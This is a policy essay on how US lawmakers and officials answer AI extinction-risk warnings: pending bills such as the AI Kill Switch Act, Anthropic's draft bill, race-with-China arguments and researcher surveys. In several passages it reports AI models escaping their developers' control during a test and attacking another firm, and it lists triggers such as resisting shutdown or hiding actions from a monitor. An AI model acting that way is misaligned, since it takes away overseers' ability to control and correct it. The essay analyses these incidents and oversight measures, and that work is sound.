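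Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the developer of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. On request, the developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who released such a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

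The bill doesn't set a minimum test result for release, so a developer that joins the program and supplies what the department asks for could release its model even if the tests went badly. Hawley and Blumenthal leave stronger measures for later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The program would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

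A senator can therefore vote for this bill without deciding how dangerous AI is, since one purpose of the tests is to help Congress judge whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity". But Congress would wait about a year for the plan and then have to pass another law, which is slow for anyone who thinks extinction could come within a few years. The bill's sponsors introduced it on September 29, 2025, and were still asking for a vote a year later. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action.

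Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

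The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown without first going to court. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". An incident could be unintended behavior that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also be a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal of its own, even if nobody is hurt.

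These last triggers matter most for extinction risk because they might allow officials to act on an early sign of lost control. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test when they escaped. A company in that position could argue that the exclusion applies, and the government could reply that the test ended once the models reached another firm's servers. The bill's text does not clearly settle the question, although the attack is one of the main reasons the bill has momentum.

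Lieu said in August that Congress needed to get the bill "across the finish line this year" because advanced models were already hacking other companies (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). House Democrats have since made him their caucus chair, and he wants the bill passed in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in early December.

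Sanders and Casar go much further with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

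The ban may cover more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would use the term AGI for a system that only matches humans. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. A regulator who accepted his assessment could conclude that the law banned a product already on sale, and the new department would then have to supervise its destruction. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans.

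The sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, and the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders had already tried to bring about a pause less directly. In March he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). That bill's findings also quote an industry leader, Sam Altman, who in 2023 called for the leading developers to coordinate.

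Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

Anthropic has made two proposals of very different strength. The first became public on October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require outside evaluators to check advanced models and would give them 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of any imminent danger. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control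 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluation and override some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that while FRONTIER sets standards for the evaluators, Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

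The court procedure drew even stronger criticism. Under the draft, the judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for safe models later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

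Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argues that a company that circulates a weak bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

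Amodei (2026) put forward the stronger proposal on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace of development. He describes it as an early outline, and it has no bill text.

The speed limit, the newest part, addresses the same danger as the July letter, that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand it. Amodei wants companies to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the legally required wait would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shorter wait illustrates the problem Amodei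 describes, that a company that waits longer than its competitors may lose ground to them.

### Why the same warning leads to different measures

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits from AI, does not want authoritarian states to build it first and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever lost that belief. Sanders starts from similar evidence about rogue models but thinks people could not control a superintelligence at all. If he is right, the extra time for testing that would be valuable under Amodei's view would be of little use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. This is a serious gap because Amodei's choice of a delay over a ban depends on that optimism.

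Officials also disagree about who should have the power to shut down AI systems. Lieu and Moran would give it to the secretary of homeland security, whereas the bill that John Kennedy tried to pass in September would leave it with the companies. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval. Export controls had recently forced the company to suspend two models, and it was in court with the Pentagon, so it had reason to fear a government that could shut down its products at will. Hashim thinks this fear explains the draft. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from unfair orders, but it would also delay justified ones.

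Other supporters, including Moran, choose a weaker measure because they want AI to keep advancing. Some welcome the attention to superintelligence but doubt that the strongest measures are wise. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban.

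The coalition for restraint crosses party lines because its members object to different things about the same companies. Sanders says a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future, an argument he has long made about wealth and political power. Hawley, a populist conservative, worries about what the technology would do to human beings. He has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," referring to the ambition to surpass human nature through technology. Moran said in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that "stewardship" means keeping people in control of what they build. In Christian teaching, the word has long meant caring for what God has entrusted to people. None of these objections depends on a particular probability of extinction, which may be why they combine so easily with the warnings.

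These allies agree more about the danger than about the remedy. Sanders wants a new cabinet department, which many conservatives would ordinarily oppose. Hawley is a partial exception, since under his own bill a federal department would get access to companies' models and consider nationalization. No vote in Congress has yet shown how many of the others would accept that much government power.

### Limits that rivals would share

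The most common objection is that American limits would only help China. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause at home unless other countries also agree to one.

Sanders replies that rivals can agree to limits. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan understood he had to sit down with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser, who would not support the ban, has also called for a deal that is "enforceable" and "verifiable". If each side can check that the other is complying, neither has to rely on trust,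 and the race argument is much weaker.

The nuclear comparison is only partly helpful. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 let inspectors visit missile sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. Missiles are large and easy to count, but anyone can copy a trained AI model onto other computers, so inspectors would probably have to watch the chips and data centers that developers need to train the largest models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could help because it would have the energy secretary outline ways to continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. Methods developed for domestic oversight might later let another country check American compliance.

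The reply is weaker for the period before an agreement exists. Sanders and Casar would begin their pause in the United States and direct the government to seek international agreements, so American companies could be stalled while diplomats negotiated. Amodei tries to avoid this by combining safety talks with China and continued export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to preserve the American lead while companies slow down. But China's leaders might see little reason to accept limits from a country that is also trying to keep them behind. Amodei notes that the White House has so far taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this would not limit either country's development.

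## Officials who read the warnings as a reason to move faster

In February 2025, a reporter asked Michael Kuiken whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken is a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and he had proposed a national program to build AGI before China does. "I would rather have the United States government with this capability," he told Axios (2025). He added that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week", though there were "definitely risks along the way".

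The reporter had asked whether anyone could control AGI, and Kuiken mostly answered a different question, about who should have it. The warnings make it easy to move from the first question to the second. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it could be more powerful than any army. A hostile government that controlled such a technology could dominate every other country, which would itself be a catastrophe. An official who reasons this way wants to prevent both extinction and defeat, and governments have long tried to prevent defeat by arming first. If the official also believes that somebody will build the technology anyway, the only decision left is who should build it.

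Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, took the same step at a House hearing in June 2025. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an AI army that has escaped human control (transcript, U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). He then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", which he expected to "surveil and suppress us at every turn" (Fox Business, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*). But a government can use AI for surveillance only if it controls the AI, which no one does in the film. Someone who fears Chinese domination through superintelligence is assuming that China could control it, while the original warning is that perhaps no one can.

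Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, is the clearest example of an official who regrets the technology but still wants to race. The more he learned about AI, he said, the more he thought "maybe humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this". But "the cat's out of the bag", and it was now "definitely a race". He accepts the danger but sees no way to stop. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the United States falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." A workable plan for stopping everyone might change Westerman's mind, but it would be less likely to persuade Mace unless she also came to think that something could be worse than a Chinese lead.

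Much of Washington's talk about an AI race with China has nothing to do with extinction. In The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, Vice President JD Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck that the AI he worried about was the kind that helps China build better weapons and more accurate missiles, and that he did not want a future war in which Americans "have the muskets, and the Chinese have the M-16s". *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026) reports that Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican, argued in September 2026 that the country should err on the side of innovation because it had to beat China. Officials can hold these views without having heard an extinction-risk warning, so the popularity of the race argument doesn't show that the warnings caused it.

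### The letter of 1939

In one famous case, scientists warned a government about a terrible weapon, and the government then built it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that German scientists would use the newly discovered splitting of uranium to make a bomb. He helped write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. In it, they warned that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" might be possible and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

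Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee with very little money. The Manhattan Project, the full program to build the bomb, began only in 1942, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was practical and the United States had entered the war. The letter therefore helped start the program, but it was far from the only cause.

Roosevelt read the letter correctly, since Szilard and Einstein had asked him to secure uranium and speed up research. In most of the recent AI warnings, the senders ask for safety measures or a slower pace, so an official who responds by racing is rejecting their advice, though he or she may have good reasons.

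The bomb program also outlasted the fear that had justified it. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost nobody else did. In 1945, Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. A government that starts racing because of a guess about its rival may find it hard to stop when the guess proves wrong.

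The comparison is weakest on control. An atomic bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, so building one first protected the United States against a German monopoly. Building a superintelligence first would not protect its builders if it escaped control, because it could kill them along with everyone else.

### The call for a second Manhattan Project

The AI version of this reasoning reached a wide audience on June 4, 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He had worked at OpenAI on Superalignment, its research into controlling AI that is smarter than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) called this "an unsolved technical problem" and wrote that failure "could easily be catastrophic", though he thought researchers could solve it. He expected AGI as soon as 2027, and expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a military advantage "perhaps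 comparable only with nuclear weapons" (chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*). He therefore concluded that the United States must stay ahead, and that its leading laboratories were practically handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this forecast.

Five months later, Kuiken's commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence. They wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating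 for AI supplies, which gives an order priority in defense procurement. They accepted that AI could become this powerful, but in this part of the report they recommended nothing to keep it safe or under human control.

The Trump administration wanted to win the race by a different route, removing obstacles for private companies. In *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025), published that July, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Representative Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, likewise argues in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race depends on smart policy, not government control. People who agree that America must win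 can therefore disagree about whether the government should direct the work or leave it to private companies.

The plan also includes some safety work. *2025 AI Action Plan*, its entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists biosecurity, evaluations of AI systems and interpretability (research into how models work internally). Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the kill-switch bill, has cited the plan to argue for investing in interpretability and control. Supporters of the race argument can also support safety research, and many would welcome it if it doesn't slow anyone down.

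### "The rival will not stop"

Officials give three reasons for racing and often mix them. The most common is that China will keep developing AI whatever America does. Vance gave this reason in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, which Catholic News Agency (2025) reported on May 21. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a former OpenAI researcher and several co-writers. AI kills everyone in one of its two endings. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

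In the fatal ending of *AI 2027*, American developers press on with a system they have reason to distrust because a Chinese project is close behind. That race causes the disaster, yet Vance treated it as a reason a pause might be impossible. Some critics blame the scenario for this, since much of its plot concerns the contest with China. Others think it remarkable that a vice president was willing to consider a pause. His words fit the second view better, because he did not reject a pause and his doubt was about what China would do.

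A strong logical argument supports Vance's worry. It assumes that China will build superintelligence regardless of what the United States does. If nobody can control superintelligence, everyone dies whoever builds it, so American restraint saves no one. If people can control it, most Americans would much rather their own government did. On these assumptions, racing is never worse than holding back and might be far better.

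But the argument works only if American speed changes neither the chance of losing control nor the date when China reaches the same capability. Both assumptions are doubtful. Developers in a hurry have less time for testing, and Chinese companies learn from American models and react to American spending. It is also an odd argument for the leading country to make. If the American lead is about a year, as Trump said in September 2026, then for that year the most dangerous system in the world will exist only if an American company builds it.

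Some people accept that China is a determined rival and still reject the case for moving faster. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified at the hearing where Krishnamoorthi showed his film clip. Beall (2025) said that America should beat China commercially and militarily, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He was open to a narrow deal with Beijing if each side could verify it. Ro Khanna has since gone further. *US and China can't afford an AI arms race* (Khanna, 2026) proposes a treaty that would include a global pause on superintelligence and kill switches for all advanced models. Both men would have America hold back only if China did too.

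### "The more careful side should lead"

A second argument holds that the first country or company to build advanced AI will shape how everyone uses it, so if somebody must go first, it should be whoever is most likely to build it responsibly and least likely to abuse it. In a democracy, courts, elections and a free press can expose mistakes that officials in an authoritarian state may hide. Jacob Coxon described a company version of this belief when he said his colleagues at Anthropic thought no one else would act responsibly.

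In *Will AI's Future be American?*, Cruz argued in September 2025 that the United States must win the AI race so that AI carries Western values instead of authoritarian ones. He promoted a bill that would give developers more freedom to test and launch products. His argument about values is reasonable when applied to censorship and surveillance, where the owner's intentions matter a great deal. It is much weaker when applied to extinction, because good intentions don't help an owner who has lost control of the AI. That risk depends on whether American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, which Cruz's argument does not establish.

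Racing can also make the leader less careful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Imperfectly aligned AI does not reliably do what people intend. Hegseth was discussing military systems, not superintelligence. Still, a government that accepts this tradeoff can't also argue that it should lead because it is more careful than its rivals.

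Every competitor can make this argument about itself. At most one can be the most careful, but all may speed up because each believes it is. Politicians seldom examine this belief closely. In June 2026, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks warned that China was eroding the American lead in a contest between a "superhero" and a "supervillain", according to *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026). Someone who sees the two countries that way is unlikely to ask for evidence about their safety practices.

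### "A lead buys time for safety"

Aschenbrenner himself takes the danger of losing control most seriously. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote. He thinks the worst situation is a close race in which both sides drop their precautions for fear that the other will get superintelligence first, whereas a country that is well ahead has time to stop and fix a problem.

This argument also implies that the leading country should wait to slow down until just before the most dangerous step. If it has a two-year lead and pauses for a year now, it will have only a year left when the systems become truly dangerous. It will have used half its lead studying weaker models, which may teach researchers less about how to control stronger ones.

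A lead in AI makes nobody safer until someone uses it to slow down. Vance told Beck that America was "probably 12 months, maybe two years" ahead and that this was "not very far ahead at all". He also called six months in AI "a lifetime". An official who thinks like this will always consider the lead too small to allow a slowdown. People who make this argument would be more convincing if they said in advance what size of lead, or what warning sign, would make them stop. Amodei has begun to do this by proposing waits between models.

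Going faster to build a lead also brings the dangerous systems closer. The extra months that the lead provides at the end may be worth less than the months researchers lost along the way, especially if the control problem is harder than Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviewed the essay's predictions and found that later research on deceptive behavior by AI models weakens the case for the essay's optimism about safety.

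Vance sounded more hesitant by September 2026. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he spoke in a podcast interview of "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain AI practices. His unease was about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses, so it was compatible with wanting to beat China.

### Slowing China down

A country can also widen its lead by holding its rival back. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The controls can slow Chinese companies while American ones continue at full speed, which is why they appeal to people who would oppose any limit at home.

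Along with its AGI program, Kuiken's commission recommended more staff to enforce export controls and a task force to find ways to limit China's "access to and development of" sensitive technologies. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with a model that rivaled American ones. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter controls.

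Anyone who supports these controls already believes that governments can slow AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology is unstoppable. One-sided controls also give China a reason to make its own chips.

The Trump administration has not always treated the lead in AI as decisive. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers for a share of the revenue. Dubach lists looser export controls among the ways events differed from Aschenbrenner's expectations. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But an official who really believed AI would determine which country dominates the world would probably not sell a rival the chips to build it. The sales suggest that the administration sees AI more as an extremely important industry than as a decisive weapon.

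### Is there a race to win?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. The space race, to which the White House plan compares AI, had a clear one in the Moon landing. A country that gets ahead in AI must keep competing, they argue, and could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Arbel and Tokson write that officials who want that should say so openly. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who wants to win the race, has conceded that the finish line is "far less clear" than it was for the Moon landing, though he suggested it might be AGI.

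AI that improves itself could be an exception. If each model quickly built a better one, even a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and because chips and electricity would still limit progress. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think automated AI research may be close, so officials can't dismiss the possibility. That possibility doesn't clearly favor racing, either, because the point where a lead would be most valuable is also where people are most likely to lose control. Arbel and Tokson call it "collective suicide" to race to that point before anyone can make such systems safe.

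Their second objection is that knowledge leaks. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra time reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Companies also copy each other by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this to its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Spies inside the first Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

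Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these require special factories and skills that engineers can't learn from a paper. AI depends partly on the chips these machines make, so export controls may preserve an advantage in computing power even when ideas spread. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Vance's estimate of a one- or two-year lead does not contradict this, because two models can score almost the same on a test while one country remains well ahead in chips and engineers.

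Leaks most weaken the argument that a lead gives America time, since a four-month lead gives very little. They do less to weaken the argument that China won't stop. A competitor close behind could overtake America during a long pause. But China would also have fewer American advances to copy, so it would probably slow down somewhat too. The two sides most need evidence about how much it would slow down.

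The third criticism is that talk of a race helps create one. When one country spends more on AI to protect itself, the other may see a threat and respond, and each then cites the other's reaction as proof that it was right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that it is hard to call the contest a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI. If so, Krishnamoorthi overstated China's push for AGI, and American officials could provoke the effort they fear. But American rhetoric can't explain the whole rivalry, because China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, years before the commission called for a Manhattan Project.

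Gilad Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, accepts that the competition is real and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win. It would help only if the lead lasted, the rules slowed companies substantially, and the benefits of speed outweighed the added danger. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation and may not carry over to AI. His simplest point, which doesn't depend on that research, is that even if America must stay ahead, officials can compare the delay from each proposed rule with the size of the lead. A two-month delay would use up a small part of a one-year lead, whereas an open-ended pause could use up all of it.

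Few officials make that comparison, and the companies have little reason to encourage it. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) calls competition with China the main argument against regulating AI. The technology investor Marc Andreessen has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who had favored regulation start saying "we need to beat the Chinese". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* describes this as part of a wider lobbying effort. Andreessen profits when AI companies face fewer rules, so officials have as much reason to question his motives as those of a chief executive who warns of extinction.

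## Officials who discount the warnings

In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Dario Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". John Curtis, a Utah Republican, called the AI industry "out of touch with everyday Americans". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that even officials who favor AI wish the founders of AI companies would stop talking about catastrophe and just build their products safely.

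This complaint differs from the race argument. Someone who wants to beat China to superintelligence agrees with those giving the warnings that the technology could determine who holds power in the world. An official who discounts the warnings may think AI is important only in the way the internet was, so that coming second would hurt American companies but would not put the country at China's mercy.

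Some people use both arguments anyway. David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now helps lead the president's council of science advisers. He has repeatedly accused AI companies of spreading fear for profit. He has also warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

### The missing mechanism

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any account of how one would kill everyone is a chain of predictions. Extinction-risk warnings seldom include details about what would fail and under what conditions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objects to "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

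Yann LeCun has a more developed reason for doubt, which Koçak and colleagues drew from a podcast interview with him. He expects developers to improve AI gradually and fix problems as they appear. If an AI tries to manipulate people, he thinks their own AI assistants will be at least as smart and will block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. That last claim weakens the race argument too, so an official can't consistently rely on LeCun to dismiss extinction risk and then warn that China might gain a permanent advantage.

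LeCun's argument depends on people surviving the first failures and learning from them, as engineers improve spam filters by studying past spam. Roman Yampolskiy says that an existential failure, unlike a security breach, allows no second chance. The rogue-agent attacks of 2026 partly support both arguments. Models escaped their developers' control, which makes the danger less speculative than in 2023, but people noticed and recovered.

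### Two surveys of AI researchers

An official who can't judge these arguments may ask what AI researchers think. The usual answer is that they give extinction a 5% chance. That figure comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted.

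The survey's extinction question had three wordings, each given to a different random group. All three covered not only extinction but also "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Participants gave the probability that | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
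| Future AI advances cause extinction within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, but it should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Most respondents probably had no settled probability in mind and made one up when they read the question.

Wording mattered even more when Grace and colleagues asked about dates. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as a weakness of expert surveys in general.

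Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He argued that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and he would rather fund researchers to assess each danger properly.

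His first objection applies to only part of the survey. Grace and colleagues told participants to assume such machines would exist when they asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be. The three extinction questions, as printed, contain no such assumption, and the medians were still 5% to 10%. His second objection is harder to answer, and the mismatch between the first two rows of the table supports it. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider extinction a real concern.

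But a bad forecast can also predict progress too late. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, three years later, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. Officials therefore can't assume that the true danger is smaller or further away than researchers guess.

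For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers were about existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, and wants policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

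Both surveys can be right, just as a homeowner can put the chance of a serious fire at 5% and still worry most about her mortgage. A question about the single greatest worry also leaves out second choices, so extinction would score zero even if every researcher ranked it just below misinformation. The people who gave the 5% median had similar priorities to those who answered the 2024 survey. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

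The 3.4% also partly reflects how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about 50 categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the three make up at most 8.4%, close to the share for misinformation. No worry dominated, even in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where each expert could choose three top concerns for the next five years and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

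In a survey of AI researchers, more than 40% of those who answered each of the three extinction questions put the chance at 10% or higher. But 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. An official is therefore wrong to say either that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction or that they consider it a fantasy.

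Neither survey is a good guide to what people inside the leading laboratories think today. About three quarters of the 2024 respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. These employees have seen systems that outside researchers have not, but they work for companies that many officials distrust.

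### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets a law or a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

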